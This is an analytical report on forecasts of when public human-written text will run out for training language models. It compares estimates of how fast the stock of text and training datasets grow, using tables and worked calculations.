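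In a footnote, Villalobos and colleagues checked what would happen if they had set the top of the range for g, the stock's annual growth rate, too low. They estimated that raising growth from 10 to 20 percent a year for ten years would add about 0.4 orders of magnitude to the stock, or roughly one year of dataset growth. Over ten years, the stock grows by a factor of 2.59 at 10 percent and 6.19 at 20 percent. The second stock is 2.39 times as large as the first, and datasets grow by almost exactly that factor in a year.

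The footnote slightly understates the delay for a crossing ten years away, because people keep writing during the extra year. With that writing included, the formula gives a delay of 15 months. But the forecast's median is only four years away, and in the central case, raising stock growth from 10 to 20 percent delays exhaustion by 6.6 months.

### Why the high-quality date moved from 2024 to 2028

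Epoch AI's second forecast put the exhaustion of high-quality text about four years later than its first. Its estimate of the stock had risen about 30-fold, from around 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. Growth of 4 to 5 percent a year would have enlarged the stock by only 6 to 8 percent in the 19 months between the two publications, so the later date is not evidence that new writing grew faster than expected.

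Villalobos and colleagues attribute the increase to two findings from 2023. In 2022 they had assumed that good training data was a roughly even mix of scraped web text and curated collections such as books and papers, so the scarce curated half limited the total. Penedo and colleagues then showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections. Because filtered web text is much more plentiful, this raised the estimate fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that developers could train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

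Together these factors come to between 10 and 25, so they account for most of the increase. Under the formula, a 30-fold larger stock adds 3.9 years at a dataset growth factor of 2.4. The published dates changed by almost exactly that much, but the match is partly luck because Epoch AI had also raised its estimate of how fast datasets grow.

The new median is much earlier than 2032 and 2040, the dates Epoch AI's 2022 forecast gave for broad web text. In 2022 Epoch AI counted 741 trillion words of it, or about 930 trillion tokens, without asking how much was fit for training. The revised forecast merged high-quality text and broad web text into one stock, larger than the old high-quality stock and smaller than the old broad one.

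The revision also reduced the importance of stock growth. In the 2022 forecast for broad text, stock growth delays exhaustion by 20 months. Cutting the gap from 370-fold to 30-fold reduces the delay to 12 months. Then raising the dataset growth factor from 1.69 to 2.4 reduces it to four months, and lowering stock growth from 7.15 to 5 percent reduces it to 2.8. Most of the reduction came from the smaller gap and faster growth in demand, so stock growth would matter more in a forecast that returned to the 2022 inputs.

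### Which inputs move the date most

The table applies the same exercise to the uncertainty within the 2024 forecast. It starts from the central case, in which exhaustion comes after 4.12 years, and varies one input at a time across the range Villalobos and colleagues give for it. The crossing formula gives the years to exhaustion.

| Input | Range | Years to exhaustion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
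| Effective stock | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens | 2.8 to 5.6 | 2.8 years |
| Dataset growth | 0.48 to 0.27 OOM a year | 3.2 to 5.9 | 2.7 years |
| Overtraining | fivefold to none | 3.1 to 4.1 | 1.0 year |
| Stock growth | 0 to 10% a year | 3.9 to 4.4 | 0.5 years |

The size of the stock and the growth of datasets each affect the projected exhaustion date almost six times as much as the growth of the stock does. However, the ranges used for these factors aren't strictly comparable. The range for the stock's size is a 90 percent interval, the one for dataset growth is a 95 percent interval, and the one for stock growth is an assumption. Developers choose how much to overtrain. If the errors in dataset growth are roughly normal, its 90 percent interval would run from about 0.29 to 0.46 OOM. Its effect on the date would then shrink to 2.2 years, and the size of the stock would clearly matter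 most.

Stock growth would still have the smallest effect on the projected exhaustion date even if its range were much wider. To match the 2.2-year shift from dataset growth, the top of the range would have to be about 36 percent a year, and nobody in this literature proposes a rate near that.

New writing delays exhaustion more when the other inputs already make it late, which varying one input at a time doesn't show. With a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens and dataset growth of 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, a fixed stock would last 7.4 years, and 10 percent annual growth in the stock would add 16 months. With 100 trillion tokens and dataset growth of 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, the same stock growth would add only 2.4 months to a wait of about two years. Stock growth therefore pushes back the late end of the forecast, around 2032, much more than the early end, and can be ignored when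 estimating how soon a shortage could arrive.

### Overtraining brings the date forward

Neither demand projection behind the 2028 median accounts for a deliberate shift towards overtraining. Villalobos and colleagues therefore built a simple model of a developer's revenues and costs to find the most profitable way to train. The result depends on how strongly demand for an AI model responds to its quality. In some cases, overtraining by a factor of up to 100 was most profitable.

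They forecast that the stock would last until 2027 with fivefold overtraining and until 2025 with hundredfold overtraining. The square-root rule reproduces both dates. Fivefold overtraining brings the crossing forward by almost a year, and hundredfold overtraining, which multiplies the dataset by 10, brings it forward by 2.8 years. For tenfold overtraining, the level they give for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the rule gives late 2026.

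Overtraining also leaves less time for new text to accumulate. In the hundredfold case, the gap is only threefold at the start, and 5 percent stock growth delays exhaustion by less than four weeks.

The 2025 date passed without any sign that a developer had used the whole stock. Epoch AI's list of models up to August 2025 contains no dataset of 300 trillion tokens. Most of the largest entries are between 15 and 36 trillion. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion, which is four times as much as any other model on the list and over six times the figure for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day.

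### Scaling to 2030

Text was one of four possible constraints in Epoch AI's report on scaling to 2030, published later in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that text would last about five years, assuming a fixed stock. In a note, it explained that the stock should grow by about 7 percent a year, or 50 percent by 2030, as population and internet access increase. It counted this growth in its final estimates but left it out of the discussion because of its "small significance".

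The arithmetic supports that judgement. A 50 percent increase in the stock is 0.18 orders of magnitude, and datasets growing 2.4-fold a year would grow by that much in five and a half months. If datasets only double every year, as the report implies, stock growth of 7 percent a year delays exhaustion from 4.9 to 5.4 years away. That delay of about half a year is small compared with the report's range for the stock, from 100 trillion tokens to 3,000 trillion if developers can use private data.

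The report gives its central figure, the size of the indexed web, as 500 trillion words in the summary and 500 trillion tokens in the section on data. Tokens must be the correct unit, because Epoch AI treats the figure as tokens when it calculates the computation needed, and because the figure is close to the June paper's 510 trillion tokens. If it were in words, the stock would be 625 trillion tokens and would last four months longer at the report's pace, which is nearly as long as the delay from six years of new writing.

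Assumptions about text quality change the projected date more than stock growth does. Epoch AI assumed that discarding poor text divides the stock by five and that repeating the rest multiplies it by five, so it counted all 500 trillion tokens. The June paper estimated 300 trillion from almost the same raw stock. At a growth factor of 2.4, the larger stock lasts seven months longer, which is a bigger change than raising stock growth from 0 to 10 percent makes.

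Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI also noted that such models might use up the text with a tenth as much computation, or less. With computation growing fourfold a year, a tenfold reduction would make the text run out about 20 months sooner. Epoch AI set this possibility aside because researchers did not yet understand how data needs scale for sparse models.

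### Forecasts from 2025

Epoch AI returned to the question the following year in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. The report estimates that datasets grow 2.7-fold a year and that the stock of public human text is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. It concludes that developers could use all of that text before 2030, especially if they overtrain. Its section on data gives no growth rate for the stock.

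Starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 and assuming the stock grows 5 percent a year, the formula projects that the largest dataset would match a stock of 100 trillion tokens in spring 2026 and one of 1,000 trillion in late 2028. Stock growth delays these dates by 19 days and two months, respectively. Leaving it out therefore did not affect a conclusion as loose as "before 2030".

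Other researchers have mostly borrowed these forecasts. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues for training on data held on phones and other personal devices. It bases its case for a shortage on Epoch AI's estimates that training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year and that the stock of 400 trillion tokens will run out in 2028. It says that at this pace models will need three orders of magnitude more data within a decade, but 2.4-fold annual growth comes to about 3.8 orders of magnitude in ten years, over six times as much. The paper is evidence of how widely the 2028 date has spread, but it doesn't independently support that date.

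Kim and colleagues give an explicit rate of stock growth, 3 percent a year, but they use it to motivate their experiments, not to forecast a date. With Qwen3's dataset, a stock of 300 trillion tokens and the growth factor of 2.7, that rate delays exhaustion by 24 days. A rate of 5 percent delays it by 40 days, to July 2027, and 10 percent delays it by under three months.

The assumed growth rate of datasets again matters more than the growth of the stock. With the stock growing 5 percent a year, exhaustion comes in late 2027 if datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, and in January 2027 if they grow 3.7-fold, Epoch AI's figure. If the 150 trillion tokens listed for gpt-oss-120b are all distinct human text, the stock was only twice the size of the largest dataset in August 2025. At 2.7-fold annual growth, the largest dataset would then have matched the stock in the spring of 2026, and new writing would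 have delayed this by 13 days.

All these dates assume that datasets of human text keep growing at their past pace. Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that they will: developers are using more of their computation to train models to reason, which needs far less human text. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek started with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems for its reasoning model R1 and had the model generate trillions more. If the largest human-text dataset grew by only 50 percent a year from Qwen3's level, a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens would last 5.2 years, and stock growth of 5 percent a year would add almost nine months.

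## Measurements of how fast public text grows

All these delays depend on the yearly growth rate of the stock, g, which nobody has measured directly. That would require two comparable counts of public text several years apart, and even a single count is uncertain by a factor of 16. Forecasters instead infer growth from things that are easier to count, such as web pages, internet users and the contents of archives. Their estimates range from about zero to 24 percent a year.

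### The indicators behind Epoch AI's range

Villalobos and colleagues based their range of 0 to 10 percent on several indicators that gave different growth rates. The lowest rate comes from the size of Google's index. They cite a 2016 study by van den Bosch and colleagues that tracked the size of search indexes for nine years, and they describe the result as random movement around a stable average. The study estimated index size from word frequencies. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 200 million results for it, the index should hold about 200 billion pages.

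Google's index could stay flat while the web grows, because Google chooses which pages to index and may drop a weak page whenever it adds a better one. Villalobos and colleagues also suspect that their sources undercount non-Western countries, where most new internet users live. They think the number of web pages has probably grown significantly.

The amount of plain text on each page has risen by 2 to 4 percent a year since 2013. If the number of pages stayed fixed, the stock of text would grow at the same rate, but some of the extra text may be padding. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examined three training datasets built from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. In all three, the median document grew longer over the years and the text became easier to compress, which usually means it is more repetitive.

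Averages from a crawl also shift when the crawler changes which pages it collects. In 2017, the number of distinct sites doubled in one of these datasets and tripled in the other two. Thomas and colleagues point out that Common Crawl widened its coverage that year to include pages within two links of a million popular domains.

Web pages seem to have lengthened more slowly in more recent crawls. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the share of pages with at least 300 words rose from 49.1 percent in January 2019 to 54.3 percent in August 2026. This shift alone could raise the average amount of text per page by at most 1.3 percent a year, though the long pages may also have become longer.

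The number of Wikipedia pages grows by 2.6 percent a year. This figure excludes text that editors add to existing pages, and Wikipedia may grow more slowly than the rest of the web because it already covers most major subjects. If the number of all web pages grew at Wikipedia's rate and each page lengthened by 3 percent a year, the total amount of web text would grow by 5.7 percent a year.

The number of internet users rises by about 2 to 4 percent a year, and one figure that Villalobos and colleagues cite is 1.8 percent. If each user writes a constant amount per year, this is the growth rate of the text added each year, not of the total stock. The stock would keep growing even if nobody new came online, because existing users would go on writing.

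Internet traffic has the highest growth rate of the indicators, at 24 percent in 2016 according to the network equipment company Cisco. It is useful only as an upper bound on the growth of public text, because most traffic is video and a page that a thousand people open counts a thousand times.

### Lost pages and archived copies

Pages also disappear. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies finding that 2 to 16 percent of links break each year, and they suggest that these losses may roughly cancel out the new pages in Google's index. In that case net growth would be about zero, but gross growth, which counts only additions, would be about 2 to 16 percent a year. Those rates are probably too high for text, because some text moves to a new address when its old link breaks.

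A developer who keeps old copies benefits from gross growth. The datasets that Thomas and colleagues studied include pages that Common Crawl saved as early as 2013, whether or not those pages are still online. However, Common Crawl holds only about 75 billion distinct addresses, less than a third of the 250 billion pages in Google's index, so it lacks copies of some lost text. A forecast should therefore use a rate between net and gross growth, closer to gross for a company with a large archive of its own.

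### Adding up what users write

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated growth by adding up what internet users write each year, as they had in 2022. The growth rate is the text written this year divided by all the text so far. Since they hold the amount per user constant, it cancels, leaving

g = users this year / total person-years of internet use so far.

Their curve for internet access starts near zero in 1950 and reaches half the world's population in 2016. With a constant population, it gives a growth rate of 7.9 percent in 2024, falling to 6.0 percent in 2030. Population growth of about 1 percent a year raises the 2024 rate to about 8.6 percent.

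Users wrote an estimated 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Estimates of the total so far range from 1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion, with a central estimate of 3,100 trillion. Dividing both yearly figures by the central estimate gives growth of 6 to 16 percent. That range is too wide because the total was calculated from the yearly amount, so a lower yearly amount also means a lower total. Dividing the low yearly figure by the low total gives about 9.5 percent, and dividing the high figure by the high total gives about the same.

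The close agreement makes the rate look better established than it is. The true rate is higher if people write more each year than they used to, because recent years then make up more of the total, and lower if people have moved from writing to video. The method also counts text on closed platforms, which may grow at a different rate from public text.

Epoch AI's 2022 forecast gives the same growth rate, 8.14 percent, for text by all internet users, text on large platforms, and images. The rates match because all three come from one curve of the number of internet users, so they are not independent measurements.

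The text on a platform grows by a smaller percentage each year if people keep writing the same amount, because the total keeps increasing. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Facebook produces 10 trillion tokens a year and has accumulated 100 trillion, because it has had a similar number of users for about ten years. That implies a growth rate of 10 percent, which would fall to 5 percent after another ten years at the same output. Reddit's estimated 75 billion new tokens a year and total of 600 billion imply a growth rate of 12.5 percent.

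### Growth rates from crawls

The 2022 forecast also gave a growth rate of almost 17 percent, based on Common Crawl. AI-written pages were still rare then, so they can't explain much of that growth. A more likely reason is that an archive's size depends on how often its operators crawl the web and how many pages they save each time.

The same problem affects a 2025 claim by Ni and colleagues that web data grows roughly linearly, meaning by about the same amount each year. They cited Common Crawl's statistics on the size of its crawls and did no analysis of their own. Between January 2019 and August 2026, Common Crawl published 71 crawls averaging 2.74 billion page captures each, or about 26 billion captures a year. If a crawler captures about the same number of pages each year, its total grows linearly whether the web itself is doubling or shrinking. Many captures are also repeat visits to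 the same page.

The amount of text people write may grow linearly, since the number of people online can't keep rising quickly for long, but the crawl statistics are only weak evidence of this. Over the few years in the worked example, assuming linear rather than compound growth hardly changes the exhaustion date.

### Human text and AI-written text

AI can now add text to the web much faster than people do, so the web's total growth can speed up even while human writing slows down. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, or 9 percent of the researchers' estimate of the indexed web's size. If OpenAI's users had published all of it, the web would have grown by that much in a year even with no new human writing.

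For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues sampled English-language pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph from each page through an AI detector. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35 percent of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

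This is a share of new websites, so it can't show whether people are writing less. Suppose people used to add 15 trillion tokens a year to a stock of 300 trillion, and 35 percent of new text now comes from AI. If the AI text adds to what people write, human text still grows by 5 percent a year and the total grows by 7.7 percent. If it replaces human text token for token, the total still grows by 5 percent but human text grows by only 3.25 percent. That slower growth in human text would cut the delay in the worked example from 2.8 months to 1.8.

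At that rate of replacement, the amount of human text on the live web would shrink if more than 3.25 percent of it disappeared each year. Most of the range for link loss is above 3.25 percent.

Estimates of the share of AI text across the whole web, including old pages, differ widely. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* puts the share at 32.8 percent of English-only pages a month later. Both studies used Common Crawl and the same open detector, Open Pangram, but the second study also used another detector, corrected for false positives and false negatives, and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text.

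Bestvater and colleagues found AI authorship on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, close to the figure from Dolezal and colleagues. The agreement is weaker than it looks because, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10 to 15 percent of the pages carried a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample of the web.

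The change in the AI share over time is more useful here, because it shows how fast total pages must grow for the number without AI text to stay constant. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that the AI share of pages in all languages has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, reaching 24 percent in August 2026. Over the last year of that period, pages without AI text fell from about 84 to 76 percent of the total, so their number held steady only if the total grew by almost 11 percent. For English-only pages, the total needed to grow by 16 percent.

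The break-even rate is much lower in the Pew figures from Bestvater and colleagues. The share of English-language .com pages with signs of AI authorship rose from 5.5 to 9.4 percent between early 2025 and early 2026, so total growth of about 4 percent would have kept the number of pages without such signs constant. If the total number of pages grew by 5 percent, the number without AI text rose slightly by Pew's figures for .com, but fell by 5 percent by the other study's figures for the whole web.

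Even the steeper decline would not mean that developers have less human text. Both studies count pages that people wrote and then had an AI model edit as AI text, and older crawls still hold human-written pages that have since gone offline. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* attributes 79 percent of the increase in AI text since December 2021 to less-connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. Only about 6 percent of pages on government and university sites have AI text. A developer who favours well-connected sites would therefore probably collect less AI text.

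None of these studies measures the growth of the effective stock, which also depends on how many new pages are good enough to train on. Thomas and colleagues found that the average educational score of documents in FineWeb-Edu, one of their three datasets, barely changed from year to year up to 2025. But FineWeb-Edu's makers had already filtered out low-scoring pages, so the average would look much the same even if the filter had begun rejecting a much larger share of new pages.

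### Extreme growth rates in the worked example

The table applies the main rates to the worked example, which has a stock of 300 trillion tokens and a largest dataset of 10 trillion that grows 2.4-fold a year. It also includes two cases in which the usable stock shrinks.

| Basis of the rate | Stock growth a year | Years to exhaustion | Change from a fixed stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest link loss, no new text and no copies | −16% | 3.24 | 7.7 months sooner |
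| Moderate shrinkage | −5% | 3.67 | 2.6 months sooner |
| Flat search index | 0% | 3.89 | none |
| Wikipedia pages | 2.6% | 4.00 | 1.4 months later |
| Text by internet users, 2024 | 9.5% | 4.34 | 5.4 months later |
| Common Crawl, 2022 forecast | 16.7% | 4.72 | 10.0 months later |
| Internet traffic, 2016 | 24% | 5.15 | 15.2 months later |

Only growth at the traffic rate would delay exhaustion by more than a year, and most of that traffic is video. All the rates are well below the 55 percent a year that would double the time until exhaustion.

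A shrinking stock also makes little difference. If the stock shrinks by 5 percent a year, exhaustion comes about 0.2 years sooner than with a fixed stock. By then, the stock has fallen from 300 trillion to 249 trillion tokens, and the largest dataset has grown 25-fold to the same size. Even if the stock shrank by 16 percent a year, as it would if people stopped publishing altogether and nobody had saved a copy of anything that disappears, exhaustion would come less than eight months sooner.

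A sudden loss of access would bring exhaustion forward more than years of gradual shrinkage would. If courts or site owners put half of the usable text off limits at the start, exhaustion would come nine and a half months sooner, even if the remaining half never shrank. Measurements of the stock's growth rate would not predict such a one-off cut in its size.

The uncertainty about g matters more if datasets grow slowly. If the largest dataset grows by only 50 percent a year from Qwen3's size, a stock of public text that shrinks by 5 percent a year would run out seven months earlier than a constant one, and a stock that grows by 10 percent a year would run out 19 months later.

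## Measurements of how fast training datasets grow

How much growth in the stock of text delays its exhaustion depends on G, the factor by which the largest training dataset grows each year. Epoch AI has published three values for G: 1.7 in 2022, 2.4 in 2024 and 3.7 in its current figures. The 2.4 value fits the largest disclosed datasets well from 2020 to April 2025, when Alibaba released Qwen3. Developers have disclosed no larger datasets since then, but the companies with the most computing power rarely publish the sizes of theirs.

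### Fitting a line to reported sizes

To estimate G, researchers plot the base-ten logarithm of each model's dataset size against the model's publication date and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is the growth in OOM a year, and G is ten to the power of the slope. For example, the logarithm of Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens is 13.18 and that of Qwen3's 36 trillion is 13.56. A line through those two points rises 0.38 OOM in just over a year, so G is a little over 2.3. With dozens of models, the line misses most of the points, and its slope depends on which models and years the researchers include.

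The 2022 value comes from *Trends in training dataset sizes*, which covers 79 language models dating back to 1990. A model was included if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, or if the model advanced the state of the art, had clear historical importance or was in important use. Training datasets grew by 0.22 orders of magnitude a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.18 to 0.28. Villalobos and colleagues gave the trend as a doubling every 15.8 months, with an interval from 11.2 to 20.9 months, so G was between 1.5 and 2.1. Growth already seemed faster after 2014, but the researchers thought the sample was too small to be sure.

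Villalobos and colleagues based the 2024 value on about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. They estimated a slope of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.48, which puts G between 1.9 and 3.0. The new sample left out the two decades before 2010 and added two years of very large datasets. The two intervals for G overlap, so the rise from 1.7 to 2.4 may be due more to the change of period than to any acceleration after 2022.

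### The typical dataset and the largest one

Epoch AI estimates that training datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, or 0.57 orders of magnitude, and publishes this figure alongside a list of models released between September 2010 and August 2025. The estimate is probably too high for forecasting when the data will run out. A fitted line gives every model the same weight, so it tracks the growth of the typical dataset, but the crossing formula requires the growth rate of the largest datasets.

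The median and largest dataset sizes have grown at very different rates. The 16 language models on the list from 2017 have a median dataset of 2 million words, because many researchers at the time tested new designs on small standard collections of text. The largest dataset that year had 130 billion words. For the first eight months of 2025, the median of 14 models is about 20 trillion words, and the largest is 36 trillion, excluding a doubtful entry for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The median therefore grew about eightfold a year and the largest about twofold. Most of the median's rise happened because models with tiny datasets dropped off the list, which can't happen again because hardly any are left.

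The largest datasets alone seem to have grown more slowly than 3.7-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3, listed in May 2020, has 370 billion words. Qwen3, 4.9 years later, has almost 100 times as much, which implies growth of 2.5-fold a year. Starting instead with Google's mT5, listed five months after GPT-3 at 1 trillion, gives 2.2-fold. Estimates from two endpoints are crude, but 2.4 lies between these two. If the largest dataset had grown 3.7-fold a year from Llama 3, it would have reached 58 trillion tokens by Qwen3's release.

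The list also seems to mix words with tokens. It gives 1.5 trillion for the smallest Llama 2 model and 2 trillion for the largest, although Meta trained both on 2 trillion tokens. At the 0.75 words per token that *Trends in training dataset sizes* assumes, 2 trillion tokens is 1.5 trillion words. Even if every older entry were in words and every newer one in tokens, the mix would raise the slope by only about 0.01 orders of magnitude a year.

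### Disclosed sizes from 2024 to 2026

Alibaba's disclosed datasets grew fastest. Epoch AI lists 7 trillion tokens for Qwen2 in June 2024, 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and 36 trillion for Qwen3 in April 2025, a fivefold increase in under 11 months. An estimate based only on Alibaba would have put G above 6.

The next large models used less text. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). Its successor, Kimi K2.5, started from that model and trained on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other media, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The two runs total 30.5 trillion tokens, but the second may have reused text from the first, so the number of distinct tokens could be much lower.

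DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller on 32 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its previous model, V3, used about 15 trillion in December 2024, so DeepSeek's datasets grew about 1.8-fold a year. However, DeepSeek was catching up with Alibaba and still used fewer tokens than Alibaba did for Qwen3.

Four technical reports from the second half of 2026 give smaller totals: *A.X K2 Technical Report*, *Motif 3*, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* and *K2-Horizon*. *K2-Horizon* describes six models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

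| Model | Date | Tokens (trillion) | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 | |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 | Includes images |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 15 | On top of Kimi K2; includes images |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 | |
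| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 8.2 | Includes synthetic text |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | Over 15 with other tokenizers |
| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | 22 | About 10 synthetic |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | November 2026 | 17.5 | Another 0.6 in later stages |

If the largest dataset had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, it would have reached about 140 trillion by November 2026. At 20 percent a year, it would have reached 48 trillion. All the disclosed figures for 2026 are below 36 trillion. However, several of the developers behind these figures are small and never had the largest dataset, so the comparison depends mainly on DeepSeek.

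Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, probably did exceed Qwen3's total. Alibaba said it had trained the model on considerably more data than its predecessor, as The Decoder reported, but gave no number in that statement. A dataset of 42 trillion tokens would mean growth of 20 percent a year since Qwen3, 50 trillion would mean about 50 percent, and 72 trillion would match a G of 2.4. "Considerably more" suggests at least 42 trillion, although some of the increase may be images.

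### What the totals include

The exhaustion forecasts are about human-written text, but the disclosed totals increasingly include other data. Almost half of K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens are synthetic (written by models). That leaves about 12 trillion from other sources, less than Meta used for Llama 3 more than two years earlier. If other developers have made the same change, the human-written part of their datasets could be shrinking while the totals hold steady.

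Some dataset totals also include images. Moonshot AI mixed them in from early in pre-training rather than adding them near the end, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) recommends this early mixing with a low proportion of images. Most of the model's 15 trillion additional tokens may therefore be text.

The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text into tokens. Motif 3's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, so its 12.5 trillion tokens hold as much text as more than 15 trillion from the other tokenizers its developers tested. A difference of 20 percent equals about two and a half months of growth at a G of 2.4. Alibaba also enlarged its tokenizer's vocabulary for Qwen3.5, from 150,000 tokens to 250,000. A larger vocabulary normally produces fewer tokens for the same text, so comparing Qwen3.5's token count with Qwen3's would somewhat understate the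 growth.

The most important gap in the evidence is the models whose developers disclose nothing about their training data. Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra out of their regression for this reason. They inferred datasets of about 13 trillion tokens from the computation those models used, while Epoch AI's list has 4.9 trillion for GPT-4, a difference of more than a year's growth. The secrecy has spread to Chinese developers. Moonshot AI did not disclose the training data of Kimi K3 when it launched the model in July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

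### The 150-trillion entry for gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation mentions only "trillions of tokens" and a training run of 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which is too vague to confirm the dataset size in Epoch AI's entry for gpt-oss-120b. That entry would suggest that growth sped up after Qwen3.

The figure of 150 trillion is probably an inference from computation, using the rule that training takes about 6 × N × D operations. For a sparse model, N includes only the parameters in use for each token, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* gives 5.13 billion of these. Epoch AI lists 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the run, so

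4.9 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 5.13 × 10⁹) ≈ 160 trillion tokens.

The result depends on how efficiently the chips ran, which OpenAI did not disclose. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit. If OpenAI's chips achieved 40 percent of the maximum, 2.1 million hours would be enough to train on about 98 trillion tokens in 16-bit arithmetic or 196 trillion in 8-bit. The chip hours may include training after pre-training, in which case both figures are too high.

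More importantly, this method counts every token the model processed, including repeats, while dataset size counts only distinct tokens. Four epochs on 38 trillion distinct tokens would take almost the same computation as one pass through 150 trillion. OpenAI may have used a dataset no larger than Alibaba's, so the entry is poor evidence about G, though it does strongly suggest heavy overtraining.

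### Demand inferred from computation

Because developers disclose so little, forecasters also estimate demand from the growth of computation. Kim and colleagues cite fourfold annual growth in pre-training computation and 3 percent annual growth in web data. Under the square-root rule, the growth in computation gives a G of 2. Measured in OOM, demand for text then grows about 23 times as fast as supply, rather than the 47 times found by comparing computation with web data directly. A year of new writing covers 16 days of growth in demand instead of eight, which is still very little.

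Several newer measures of computation show less than fourfold growth. Most of those in the table come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which summarises its research up to November 2026. The first row is Epoch AI's long-run trend for leading language models. The last column is the square root of the growth factor.

| Measure of computation | Growth factor a year | Implied G |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 | 2.2 |
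| Anthropic's spending on computation | 4 | 2.0 |
| Capacity of the largest AI data center | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's spending on computation | 3 | 1.7 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 1.6 |

None of the last four rows measures the computation in a single training run. Spending includes the cost of running models for users, which may grow faster than training, but chips also improve, so a dollar buys more computation each year. Training runs can also grow faster than the world's chip supply for a while, if one developer takes a larger share of the chips. The range of 1.6 to 2.2 is therefore only a rough guide, but it makes a G of 3.7 look implausible for the coming years. Villalobos and colleagues also expected an eventual slowdown, and their computation-based projection falls below the historical trend after about 2030.

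The square-root rule describes how much text a developer would want for compute-optimal training, but recent models depart from it. The larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models, for example, uses 49 billion parameters for each token and the smaller uses 13 billion, so the larger took almost four times as much computation to train. Under the rule, the larger model would have been trained on twice as much text. DeepSeek trained it on only 3 percent more, so nearly all of the extra computation came from the model's size.

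The K2 Team even trained its largest model on less text than its smaller ones. It had a corpus of 22 trillion tokens and trained four smaller models on that many, but it trained the largest on only 15.1 trillion in pre-training and 1.9 trillion in a later stage. The smallest of the four, with 3.8 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables, was trained on almost 6,000 tokens per parameter. Developers who overtrain small models this heavily could make their models much larger without collecting more text.

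### The shift towards reinforcement learning

Developers now also spend computation on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. This needs little human text, so if pre-training's share of computation falls, demand for text grows more slowly than one would expect from the growth in total computation.

Suppose a developer's total computation grows fourfold a year, while the share used for pre-training falls from 90 to 50 percent over two years. Pre-training computation then grows almost threefold a year, so G falls from 2.0 to 1.7. Once the share stops falling, G returns to 2.0.

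Computation would have to shift drastically away from pre-training to bring G down to 1.2. For datasets to grow only 20 percent a year under the square-root rule, pre-training computation could grow only 44 percent a year. If total computation grew fourfold a year, pre-training's share would have to fall from 90 percent to about 12 percent in two years. Some developers may be heading that way, but the K2 Team still spent most of its computation on pre-training in 2026, and reinforcement learning for its flagship model took less than five days. A slowdown to 1.2 would more likely come from developers putting their pre-training computation into larger models, as DeepSeek did, or from slower growth in total computation.

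### What slower demand would do

The effect of stock growth depends strongly on which of these growth rates holds. The table applies the crossing formula, starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 and an effective stock of 300 trillion, which is 8.3 times as large.

| Dataset growth factor (G) | Years to exhaustion, fixed stock | Delay from 5% stock growth (years) | Delay from 10% stock growth (years) |
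|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 2.0 | 3.1 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 11.6 | 4.2 | 12.7 |

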